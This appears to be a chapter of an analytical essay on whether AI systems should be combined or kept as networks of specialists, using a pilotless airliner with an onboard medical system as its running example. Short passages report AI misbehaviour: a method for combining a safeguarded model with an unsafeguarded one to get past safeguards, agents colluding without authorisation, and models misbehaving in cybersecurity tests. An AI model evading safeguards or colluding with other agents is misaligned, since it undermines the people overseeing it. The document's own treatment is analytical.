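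*The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system* divides the work similarly. In a life-threatening emergency, the crew must act on the information they have aboard, while routine care can combine local support with help from Earth.

A delay can do harm even when the answer arrives in time. Karasinski (2025) reviews experiments on communication delays. In one, performance was worse when delays were longer. In another, teams with a delay took much longer to repair a failed system. The second experiment also suggested that teams with no delay may have been more likely to make the wrong repair, so waiting may have had some benefit.

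*How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes NASA and Google's proof of concept for an AI assistant that would help a crew's medical officer on such missions diagnose and treat symptoms without contact with Earth. The first version depended on a cloud connection. Red Hat, whose software the project uses, says the assistant now runs entirely on a local computer and that NASA is testing it on the ground with a twin of a computer aboard the space station. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology*, reports that the project added an ultrasound device and AI guidance in a simulated mission, which reduced the need for help from Earth.

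There is little evidence yet of how good such an assistant would be. Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE)*, gave a version of it a practical exam of the kind medical students take. Three doctors scored it at 74% on a case of flank pain, 80% on ear pain and 88% on an ankle injury. According to the abstract, it did better at diagnosis than at recommending treatment, and it sometimes struggled with complex cases. Mission planners can't use scores from a three-case exam to work out what share of sick astronauts it would treat successfully.

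The assistant also has no hands, so it can't operate on a patient. *Severe traumatic injury during long duration spaceflight* argues that a Mars ship needs someone or something aboard that can, and that for now the best choice would be a broadly trained emergency doctor with surgical skills who can improvise. This supports breadth only within medicine, since the doctor doesn't also have to navigate the ship.

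### The South Pole and submarines

Isolated medical posts on Earth have faced the same choices for decades. In 1999 Jerri Nielsen, the only doctor at the American South Pole station, found a lump in her breast during the winter, when aircraft could not land. Cancer specialists in the United States advised her by satellite link, which was available for part of each day. She took a sample of her own tissue with help from colleagues who had no medical training. An aircraft dropped medicines by parachute, and she began chemotherapy months before a plane could collect her.

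Breast cancer usually develops slowly, so a link that works for a few hours a day is nearly always available in time. The specialists' advice still depended on someone at the station who could take the sample and give the drugs, and the only person there with those skills was the patient herself.

Leonid Rogozov had less time when he developed appendicitis in 1961 as the only doctor at a Soviet Antarctic station. Bad weather ruled out a flight, so he removed his own appendix under local anaesthetic while colleagues handed him instruments and held a mirror. Even with a perfect link to a surgeon in Moscow, he would still have needed to be able to operate.

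A submarine may stay out of contact because a radio signal can give away its position. The US Navy usually sends its submarines to sea with an independent duty corpsman, who is not a doctor but has had about a year of extra training. The corpsman treats common complaints and tries to keep a seriously ill sailor alive until the captain can arrange an evacuation. The Navy therefore relies on a limited medical generalist and accepts that some patients will have to wait for a specialist.

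### Comparing the remedies

The table compares possible remedies for passengers hurt in rough weather, for whom the link works 75% of the time. It uses the same invented success rates as before. It assumes that the copy of the specialist is as good as the original, and that a fixed rule to head for the nearest airport when the link is down raises f from 0.30 to 0.50.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
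|---|---|
| One link alone | 79% |
| The same link, plus a rule to divert when it is down | 84% |
| Two links, if each is also down half the time that the other is down | 87% |
| Two links that fail independently | 91% |
| One link, with an onboard generalist as fallback | 92.5% |
| A copy of the specialist aboard | 95% |

A second link helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Two satellite dishes on the same roof may both lose contact in the same storm. On a Mars mission, a relay spacecraft well ahead of or behind the Earth in its orbit could end the blackout by passing messages around the Sun, but McBrayer and colleagues calculate that the detour would add about five minutes to the delay each way.

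A system can enter a safe state without a specialist's help, but not every job has a safe state. Mars rovers stop most of their work when the Sun disrupts contact, but McBrayer and colleagues note that a crew can't do that. A robotaxi can park, provided it doesn't block a fire station. An airliner can divert, but over an ocean the nearest runway may be two hours away.

An onboard generalist is most useful when nobody can predict which skill the crew will need. A ship could carry twenty specialist systems and still face a problem that none of them covers. This is the best argument for breadth in places with poor connections, and it grows stronger the further the crew is from help. But the broad system can be a medical one, like the submarine's corpsman, and remain separate from the system that steers the vessel.

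The local copy does best in the table because it lets the crew get medical advice without a link. The airline can install it as a separate product with no access to the flight controls, and the flying system would still be unable to answer a medical question, so the two don't form a combined system. A poor connection is therefore a good reason to carry medical skill aboard, if the airline can afford it, but not to build that skill into the system that flies the plane.

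A small spacecraft might have enough space or power for only one computer, so its designers might want one model to do everything. They could still run two separate programs on that computer if they partitioned it well, though two models need more storage than one.

A local copy still needs current information about hospitals from the ground, and it goes out of date unless the crew can install updates, though a slow link is enough for that. It will also make the same mistakes as the version on the ground. Even on board, one event could both create the need for help and remove it, since a cabin fire that injures passengers could also destroy the computer needed to help treat them.

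## What a network of specialists costs and what new faults it brings

A separate medical system, whether aboard or on the ground, has to exchange messages with the system that flies the airliner. Those exchanges can fail even when both systems work well on their own.

### One request through the network

A passenger tells a flight attendant that his chest feels tight, and she types this into the cabin screen. The software first has to recognise an emergency. If it records the complaint as discomfort from a cramped seat, no specialist will receive the case.

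Next, the network has to choose a specialist. Heart attacks and panic attacks can both make the chest feel tight, so a network with separate services for heart disease and mental health could send the case to the wrong one. That service may not correct the error, because a system trained only on anxiety has little basis for identifying a heart attack.

The software then hands off the facts to the heart service. Suppose the passenger mentioned taking a tablet for erectile dysfunction that morning, but the software left this out of its summary. Working from that summary, the heart service reasonably recommends nitroglycerin, a common drug for chest pain that can make blood pressure fall dangerously in someone who has taken such a tablet.

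The answer can also go wrong on its way back. It may arrive late, or without its units, so that the crew can't tell milligrams from tablets. It may conflict with another system's duties, as when the medical system advises landing at an airport that the flying system considers unsafe. It may also be unclear which system should act. The aircraft might divert while each system leaves it to the other to call an ambulance. Or both might tell the crew to give aspirin, and the passenger would get two doses.

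A combined system could also miss the emergency or overlook the tablet, but it doesn't have to choose a specialist or condense a conversation into a message.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar faults in teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue a task over several steps. In one case, an agent told another to log in to a service with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the service required a phone number, but didn't report this, and the login failed. The paper identifies 14 types of failure, including withheld information, ignored input and missing checks. The teams studied failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the software, but most used models that are now old.

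Those 14 types are not a complete list of hazards. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and 63% of them were of types not on that list.

### When the medical system and the flying system disagree

Suppose the medical system advises landing as soon as possible to treat a passenger, but the flying system has a report of ice on the nearest runway. In this invented case, the icy airport is 40 minutes away and a safe one is 110 minutes away. The passenger has a 5% chance of dying if the aircraft lands at the icy airport and a 15% chance if it goes on to the safe one. Trying to land on the ice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 200 people aboard.

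The expected number of deaths is about 0.25 (0.05 + 0.2) at the icy airport and 0.15 at the other, so the aircraft should fly on to the other airport. If the chance of a crash on the ice were 1 in 10,000, the expected number at the icy airport would fall to 0.07, and by this measure the aircraft should land there.

The two systems might send the same messages in both cases, "land at once" and "runway unsafe". Whoever makes the decision needs the estimates behind those messages to tell the cases apart. A combined system would have both estimates in one place, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to the other passengers is acceptable for the sake of one. Many airlines would refuse to add up deaths this way.

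The pilot makes this decision on today's flights, so an airliner without a pilot needs a rule that everyone has agreed on before take-off. The simplest is a veto, which would let the flying system reject any runway outside its safety limits, whatever the medical system advises. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) tested a similar rule for marking essays. Three AI agents judged content, structure and language, and a "chairman" agent could veto or cap the overall mark so that good scores elsewhere couldn't hide a serious weakness. Together, the agents used four times as much computing as a single agent and were only slightly better overall.

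A veto is easy to check, but it discards information. In the 1-in-10,000 case it might still send the passenger on the longer flight. Even so, a clear rule about who decides is better than none. When Cemri and colleagues gave one agent in a team the final say, the team's success rate rose by 9.4%.

The two systems may also serve different organisations. A medical company that expects to be blamed for any death may advise landing whenever it is in doubt, while the airline pays for the diversion. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which their goals differ. Better messages can solve miscoordination but may not resolve conflict.

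*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that act for different people or organisations and hold private information. It found some failures that don't occur in teams with a shared coordinator and workspace, while a few others, such as losing a shared conversation history, disappeared. So an airline that tests both systems in its own laboratory, with full access to each, could miss faults that appear only when another company runs one of them.

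### The arithmetic of handoffs

Specialists can be better at every step and still do worse as a network. Suppose an emergency involves five steps that must all succeed, and that a specialist succeeds at each step with probability 0.98 and a generalist with probability 0.97. The five specialists also need four handoffs, which the generalist avoids.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of success |
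|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, handoffs at 0.99 | 0.98⁵ × 0.99⁴ | 87% |
| One generalist | 0.97⁵ | 86% |
| Five specialists, handoffs at 0.98 | 0.98⁵ × 0.98⁴ | 83% |

More generally, if specialists succeed at each of n steps with probability s, a generalist with probability g, and each handoff with probability h, the network does better when

h > (g/s)^(n/(n − 1))

In this example, h must be above about 0.987, so the failure rate of a handoff can be only slightly higher than the difference in skill between a specialist and the generalist at one step.

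Checking each handoff or having fewer of them would make the network more reliable. Pilots do such a check when they repeat an instruction back to air traffic control. If reading back corrects three-quarters of failed handoffs, the success rate of each handoff rises from 0.98 to 0.995, and the network succeeds about 89% of the time. The network does equally well without checks if one medical system handles the first four steps and the flying system handles the last, with each step and the single handoff still at 0.98. This favours one medical system over separate services for diagnosis, drugs and doses.

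Handoffs matter even more when the systems are very reliable, as they would have to be on an airliner. Suppose each specialist fails once in 100,000 attempts and the generalist twice as often. Over five steps, the generalist fails about once in 10,000 emergencies. If each of the four handoffs fails once in 1,000 attempts, the network fails about once in 250 emergencies, 40 times as often as the generalist. Better specialists would hardly help, because nearly all the failures come from the handoffs.

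The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier mistake. In practice, a later step can correct a bad handoff, for example when a medical system asks about recent tablets before it recommends a drug. The calculation also assumes that the generalist loses nothing between steps, although a language model may overlook a fact from early in a long conversation.

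### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked work. Decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion. The researchers tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Each arrangement had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget.

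The table shows a single agent's success rate and how far above or below that rate the best and worst kinds of team were, in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
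| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can study regulation and news while others read company filings and assess operations, without waiting for each other. A single agent searched these sources one after another and didn't explore any of them deeply enough.

The Minecraft tasks are hard to divide well because each action depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check supplies that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The first two assignments were unnecessary, and the messages about them used computing that the team needed for planning.

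In an in-flight emergency, the flying system can check runways and weather while the medical system questions the passenger. But choosing a drug and then a dose is more like the Minecraft tasks, and so is landing the plane.

Averaged over all the tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. A centralised team also took 27.7 turns of reasoning per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. The best team size may depend on the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications, each agent used the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

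Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not rates of failed tasks. Single agents failed at about 53% of tasks, independent teams at 63% and centralised teams at 54%. The coordinator's checking helped, but the difference in failure rates between independent and centralised teams was much smaller than the difference in error amplification.

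### Giving one agent the same resources

A team of five agents makes at least five times as many calls to a model as one agent that answers once. To find out whether teamwork helps, researchers have to give the single agent the same resources, perhaps by letting it answer several times and taking the most common answer.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of agent teams. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that answered repeatedly or had a matched budget. Teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they had no advantage over repeated attempts. In one study, a model scored 67.0% with one attempt, five agents that debated scored 71.5%, and a vote among five answers without debate scored 74.7%.

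Debate can also cost more than it appears to, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, K agents that debate for T rounds use as much text as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the combined length of a question and its answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the questions, this is 10 + 10, or 20 answers.

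Other tests had similar results. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that a single agent matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts, when both could use the same amount of text for thinking. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of the information in its context. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a three-role team given two to three times as much computing as one agent got the same score, 0.739.

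These results are weaker evidence against specialist networks than they appear, because many of the teams consisted of copies of one model with different instructions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agents shared the same base architectures and differed only in size and assigned role. When they mixed models in 13 further arrangements, the centralised teams did worse than teams of only the stronger model, and the decentralised ones did slightly better. But none of the agents had the specialised training that would distinguish a medical system from an autopilot, and assigning a role to a general model doesn't provide that training.

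The same caution applies to their most robust result, that teams tend to lose their advantage once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. Any system fit to treat passengers would be far above that level. But the result concerns help from agents with much the same skills, so we can't use it to predict whether an excellent flying system would gain from calling an excellent medical one.

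### When messages add information

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, messages between agents can add information only if the agents hold different evidence, as when the medical system has the heart tracing and the flying system has the runway report. If every agent starts with the same facts, their messages can't contain anything about the answer that wasn't already in those facts. Discussion may still help a model think, but so may giving one agent more time.

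Sometimes evidence is useful only when someone combines all of it. Suppose three agents each know the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the results doesn't help answer it, because the answer depends on all three. An emergency in which the right decision depends on the symptoms, the drug history and the runway could be similar, and a handoff that omitted one of them could make the other two misleading.

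Debating agents need different evidence, but having it is not enough. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested an open model on a task in which each agent saw only part of the evidence and the group had to combine it. The agents that debated did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers, even though they had useful evidence to share.

### How discussion can mislead a good specialist

Discussion can correct an agent that is wrong, but it can also persuade one that is right to change its answer. Suppose a share p of agents are right, and in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, while a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The share that are right then changes by

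(1 − p) × a − p × b

and this is negative when p is above a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. A round of discussion would raise a group that is 60% right to 66%, but lower a group that is 90% right to 84%.

If a group is right 99.9% of the time, discussion will lower its accuracy unless it is at least 999 times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one. The formula ignores how many of the other agents are right, which would normally affect how persuasive they are. Still, it shows why a highly reliable specialist may have more to lose than to gain from debate.

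*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) documents this kind of failure in practice. The researchers examined 3,211 failed team discussions on subjects including medicine, finance and programming. Agents often agreed too early, ignored dissent or suppressed a correct minority answer. Many failures began only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Because the researchers selected only failed discussions, their results don't show how often discussion helped.

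On the airliner, the flying system doesn't have to debate the diagnosis to use the medical system's estimate of how long the passenger can wait. If a second medical opinion is worth having, the two systems should each answer before seeing the other's answer.

### Narrow parts in a broad network

A network of specialists may be able to do much more than any one of them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence could first appear this way. They call it "patchwork AGI" and name Drexler's AI services as a precedent. Their example is a financial report that none of the agents involved could produce alone. One agent coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the filings, and a fourth writes programs to analyse trends.

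The researchers, from Google DeepMind, expect demand for cheap, specialised agents to encourage such networks. They warn that a network could gain broad abilities suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinator, or gradually if agents could find and pay each other for missing skills without a coordinator. This might happen without anyone noticing. They suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents can do routinely but no member can do alone, and for lasting clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

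This is a hypothesis, and the overhead of coordination is evidence against it. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results in which the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7.2 they measured for one. The formula comes from small teams working closely on one task, though. In a large network where each agent calls only one or two others, the number of turns need not grow as quickly. Tomašev and colleagues add that software agents can communicate much faster than people.

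Even a small network can do things its designers ruled out for each part. Hammond and colleagues warn that harmless systems can acquire new capabilities or goals when combined, and that errors that are acceptable in isolation can compound. They cite 2024 work by Erik Jones and colleagues, who showed how a person could misuse two models together in a way that neither maker could have found by testing its own model alone. A capable model with safeguards handled the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a harmful task, and a weaker model without safeguards did the rest.

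Agents may also cooperate when their designers don't want them to, which Hammond and colleagues call collusion. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had coordinated in ways nobody had authorised.

Under least privilege, the airliner's medical system has no access to the flight controls. But if it reports that the passenger needs a hospital within 40 minutes, the flying system may divert the aircraft, so an attacker who controlled the medical system could still influence the route. The flying system has to check every such request against fuel, weather and runway limits. The safety case has to cover what the systems can do through each other as well as what each can do alone.

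### What a network makes easier

A network also gives engineers places to look for faults. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, recommends that agents exchange information in a fixed format, which ordinary software can check before anyone acts on it. A medical handoff might require entries for age, allergies and all drugs taken in the past day. If the cabin software had left the last entry blank, the network would have rejected the message and asked the passenger about his tablets.

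*Maat* (2026) describes automatic checks of this kind, which confirm that a message contains the required information and that its references to people and things stay consistent from one handoff to the next. They can't establish whether an entry is true. If the passenger is embarrassed about the tablet and answers "none", the form is complete but the advice is still dangerous.

A combined neural network passes no such message from the medical job to the flying job, so engineers have no obvious place to put such a check. They could have the network write its medical conclusion in the same fixed format before choosing an airport, but they would also need evidence that the choice depended on the written conclusion.

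Xu also recommends separating the agent that plans from the agent that acts, and giving the acting agent strict permissions. The planner could then propose a diversion, while a guard refused any airport outside the approved limits.

An airline can also replace one specialist, such as the medical system, with a better one without retraining the others. However, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that updating one agent's software can change how the whole network behaves, and that any updated agent needs new tests. The new medical system might use "urgent" for cases the old one called "serious", and the flying system might divert the plane more often as a result.

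The amount of retesting depends on the number of connections. If ten specialists all exchange messages directly, they have 45 connections, and replacing one specialist affects nine of them. If they communicate only through a coordinator, replacing one specialist directly affects only one connection. But every job then depends on the coordinator, and replacing it affects all ten connections.

Finally, the airline can set a limit on each specialist and enforce it from outside. For example, it can cap how many diversions the medical system may request before a person reviews them. If the medical system starts giving strange advice, the airline can disconnect it and call a human doctor while the flying system keeps running.

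## Why companies do or do not build a combined system

An airline can buy a combined system only if a company sells one, which depends on two business decisions that people often treat as a single decision. First, a developer decides whether to train one base model for many jobs. Then a company that makes products from that model decides whether one product should be responsible for several of those jobs. Companies have good reasons to share a base model and still sell separate products.

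### Spreading the cost of training

Four years after Drexler proposed his AI services, some readers thought the spread of shared base models had weakened the economic case for the proposal. They had assumed developers would train a new model for every task, although Drexler may not have meant that. Training from scratch each time is affordable when models are small, but very wasteful when a good model is very expensive, because every developer pays again to teach its model English.

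The saving comes from fixed costs, which a company pays once however many products it sells. Suppose a developer can train a model for a single job for $300 million. Alternatively, it can train a broad base model for $1 billion and adapt it to each job for $20 million (all the prices in this section are invented). In millions of dollars, k jobs cost

300 × k with separate models, or 1,000 + 20 × k with a shared one

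so the shared model is cheaper from the fourth job onwards. Ten jobs cost $1.2 billion instead of $3 billion. A developer that has already paid for the base model can also enter a new field for $20 million, while a newcomer has to spend $300 million. The same readers of Drexler concluded that a handful of companies would supply nearly all the base models, and that most important AI systems would be modified versions of them.

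Scarce data also favours broad training. Shakespeare left only 154 sonnets, so a developer who wants a model to write Shakespearean sonnets has to train it on general English first and then tune it on the sonnets. A developer with a trillion of them could train on sonnets alone. A model that starts with broad training can still become a product that only writes sonnets.

There are other reasons to make the product itself broad. A buyer may not know which tasks will come up, and finding or building a narrow system for each may take too long. Separate systems also need coordination, much as three people cooking one meal have to keep track of who is doing what. A general system can also be easier to use, because people can ask for a translation or a summary in ordinary language instead of learning a separate tool for each.

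However, two systems that each do one task well are often easier to make than one system that does both. For years, researchers found it easier to train a program to play one Atari game than to play them all. Large organisms tend to have more specialised cells than small ones, and complex economies have more specialised workers.

The argument from unknown tasks is much weaker for high-stakes work. A flying system might be able to give correct advice on treating a snake bite, but the airline couldn't rely on that ability until someone had tested it. The argument from coordination still applies, and it is strongest when the jobs have to exchange information constantly.

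*Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* raises the concern that making base models larger brings diminishing returns. In the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, doubling a model's parameters reduced its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 5%. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* also offers the counterargument that software markets disproportionately reward the best product. If the leading search engine earns a hundred times as much as the runner-up, a tiny improvement can justify a very large expense. This helps explain why a few companies keep training larger base models, but it gives them no reason to combine flying and medicine in one product, since an airline wants the best pilot and a hospital wants the best doctor.

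### Running costs and cheaper specialists

A company pays for computing every time its system answers, and small models need less of it per answer. Air Street Press' *Alchemy doesn’t scale*, an essay from an investment firm, compares using the most powerful general model for everything to driving a Ferrari in a crowded city. It also gives the example of Nvidia's attempt to sell its Tegra chip for phones and tablets. Nvidia was strong in graphics, but a battery limits how much power a chip can use. Rivals could match the quality at a lower price and with longer battery life, and Nvidia left the market.

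Whether a cheaper specialist is worth building depends on how much work it will do. Suppose a large general model costs 2 cents an answer and a small specialist costs 0.2 cents. If the specialist costs $5 million to make and test, it pays for itself after

$5,000,000 / $0.018

or about 278 million answers.

| Job | Answers a day | Time to recover the $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| A popular translation service | 1 billion | 7 hours |
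| Flying 1,000 aircraft for ten hours a day, with ten commands a second | 360 million | 19 hours |
| Advising 84 airlines on sick passengers, with 100 answers a call | 10,700 | 71 years |

At 2 cents a command and ten commands a second, the general model would add $720 to the cost of each hour in the air, so an airline would want a small, fast model for flying. The medical job could use the largest model available, because running costs hardly matter there. If a combined system used one model for both jobs, the airline would have to either pay with every command for knowledge that flying doesn't require or give sick passengers a smaller model than it could afford.

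Air Street invests in AI start-ups, so it has a stake in there being room for them. Its essay, written in the time of GPT-4, assumed that very capable general models would be expensive to run. Prices for a given level of skill have fallen quickly since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model matched or beat Fable 5 on programming tests at roughly half the cost per task, less than three months after Fable 5 came out. These are Anthropic's own figures, and small models have become cheaper too, so a specialist may keep its relative advantage. But if the cost per answer fell to 0.2 cents for the large model and 0.02 cents for the small one, the specialist would need to give 2.8 billion answers to recover its cost.

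Another argument from Air Street Press has held up better. It points out that medical exams are only a proxy for a doctor's skills, so even a very powerful general model would need tuning, detailed human evaluation and adversarial testing before a regulator allowed it in a clinic. Improving a model therefore doesn't remove the work of preparing it for a specific job.

### Costs that combining products does not save

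Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, give a general account of where that work goes. They argue that designers have to trade off generality, accuracy and simplicity, and they draw the trade-off with the formula

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

where S is simplicity, A is accuracy, G is generality, and α and β set the shape of the curve. Take α = 2 and β = 1. A system with A and G both at 0.6 has a simplicity of 1 − 0.72, or 0.28. Raising its accuracy to 0.8 without making it more complex means cutting generality to about 0.28. Keeping generality at 0.6 means that simplicity falls to zero.

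The formula is a way of thinking, since nobody has measured these quantities for real systems. The argument about chatbots is more useful. According to Hasan and colleagues, chatbots have moved the complexity to engineers, data teams and compliance staff. They seem to escape the trade-off because they hold a great deal of knowledge and the user only has to type a question. Bank of America's data scientists, for example, have updated its assistant Erica more than 50,000 times to keep the conversation simple for 42 million clients.

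For work in which accuracy matters most, such as medical diagnosis and safety-critical engineering, they expect companies to add layers to a general model, including tuning, approved documents for the model to consult, guardrails, monitoring, staff training and human oversight. Each layer makes the product better at its task but narrower. They also say that broadening a specialist model is much harder than narrowing a general one, partly because networks lose old skills when trained on unrelated ones. A company that wanted to sell both an AI pilot and an AI doctor would therefore start from a general model and build separate layers for each.

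Combining the two products would save very little of this expense. Suppose a company pays $5 million a year to license a base model for each product. It also spends $40 million a year on testing, approval and support for its medical product, and $300 million on the same work for its flying product. The total is $350 million, and selling both as one product would save at most one licence fee, or 1.4%. If medical updates then forced the company to reassess the combined product's flying, doing so once could cost more than the company had saved.

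The two halves also have different customers. Most buyers of medical AI are hospitals and clinics, which do not need an autopilot, and a cargo airline may have no passengers to treat. Flight software runs on certified computers in aircraft that stay in service for decades, and operators prefer to change it rarely. Medical guidelines change every year, and a clinic can run its software on an ordinary computer or in the cloud. A company that combined the products would have to update both on the same schedule, which would be too fast for aircraft operators or too slow for hospitals and clinics.

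### Marcus's case for narrow tools

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, argues in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that companies should put less effort into general systems and concentrate on narrow tools built for particular problems. He gives Waymo and Google DeepMind as good examples. He says general-purpose chatbots have always been prone to errors, which may be why they haven't delivered the profits that many people predicted.

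He supports the claim about profits with a study by MIT's NANDA initiative, in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilots found little or no return. But the study also counts against his conclusion, because it found that about 40% of organisations had put general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT into use, while only 5% had done so with tools made for a particular task. Custom tools can fail because they fit badly into people's work, even if their narrowness makes them accurate. The 40% doesn't show that general systems are profitable, since putting a chatbot into use is easier than making money from it.

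Marcus also cites a forecast that AI companies' revenue will fall $800 billion short by the end of 2030. That date is four years away, and demand has so far been strong, at least for programming tools such as Claude Code. Heavy use shows that customers find a general model worth paying for, but not that their own profits have risen or that the model's supplier will recover its training costs.

The safety evidence from 2026 partly supports him. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its newest model could cause catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Waymo's researchers have reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

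But Waymo's cars blocked fire engines during the San Francisco power cut despite their narrow purpose, and clinical tools made for doctors did worse than general chatbots in two of the three medical comparisons described earlier. Marcus has a stronger case when he asks for tools engineered for a particular problem. Companies can do that engineering on top of a general model, and several in medicine now do.

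### Health products from general AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both entered healthcare in January 2026, and neither built a medical model from scratch. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) described a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory, files and encryption. ChatGPT could use facts from a person's other conversations, such as a recent house move, when answering a health question, but health information never passed into those conversations. OpenAI had worked with more than 260 doctors on the product but said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

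Hospitals got a different product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI says the product uses GPT-5 models built for healthcare and cites sources in its answers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* lists what hospitals can control, including where their data is stored, the encryption keys and a log of who did what. Hospitals can also sign the contract that US health privacy law requires of companies handling patient records. A third version, ChatGPT for Clinicians, is for individual doctors who sign up on their own, according to TechTarget.

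Anthropic followed a week later. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare one week after OpenAI's hospital push* reports that the product used Opus 4.5, the company's general model at the time. Anthropic connected the model to databases of medical research, diagnosis codes and US government insurance rules. Consumers could also link their own health records.

These companies sell the same kind of model as several products because patients, doctors and hospitals want different things. For example, hospitals will pay for audit logs that patients would rather not see.

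OpenAI removed one barrier in July by moving its consumer health feature into the main ChatGPT experience when it opened the feature to everyone in the United States (EMARKETER, *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*). With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now consider a dietary restriction when it suggests a restaurant, or a recent injury when it plans a weekend outing (MacRumors, *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Now Rolling Out to U.S. Users*, 2026). OpenAI combined these jobs because they need the same information. But choosing a restaurant is not a high-stakes job, and OpenAI still tells people to consult a professional about serious decisions.

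OpenAI has expanded its hospital product mainly by connecting it to other software. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that in November OpenAI added more than 20 plugins and agents that can operate other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes this as bringing healthcare tools into one conversation. A nurse may therefore see a single assistant even though separate products do much of the work.

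### One model with different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical parameters. Anyone can use Fable, but in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, its safeguards block certain tasks that could help an attacker. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

Anthropic has separate verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity, so a laboratory that qualifies to use the model for biology doesn't automatically get access to its hacking capabilities. This lets the company sell the same model to customers with very different needs without giving every customer everything it can do.

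A third product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.1 but only searches a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it. Narrowing the task allowed Anthropic to offer the abilities of a restricted model to far more customers without changing the model's parameters. Google did change the parameters for its cyber product in 2023, when it trained its general PaLM 2 model further on security material to make Sec-PaLM.

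Safeguards of this kind also make a general product worse for some honest users. Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1 will sometimes block harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the earlier Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This is a sensible protection against misuse, but it gives a toxicologist with a legitimate question a good reason to buy a separate product.

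### Tesla and Waymo

Tesla makes the boldest claim about sharing technology between physical jobs. When it announced a humanoid robot in 2021, it said the robot would use the same computer and much of the same AI as its cars. A year later, its engineers showed the robot recognising its surroundings with a vision network adapted from the one in its cars.

Tesla's cars and its robot both have to work out from camera images where the ground ends and an obstacle begins, so it is plausible that they could share that part of the system. But a robot can't learn from driving data how hard to grip an egg, and Tesla's demonstrations don't show how much the robot gains from the cars' data. Tesla also plans to sell the robot as a separate product, with its own body, controls and hazards.

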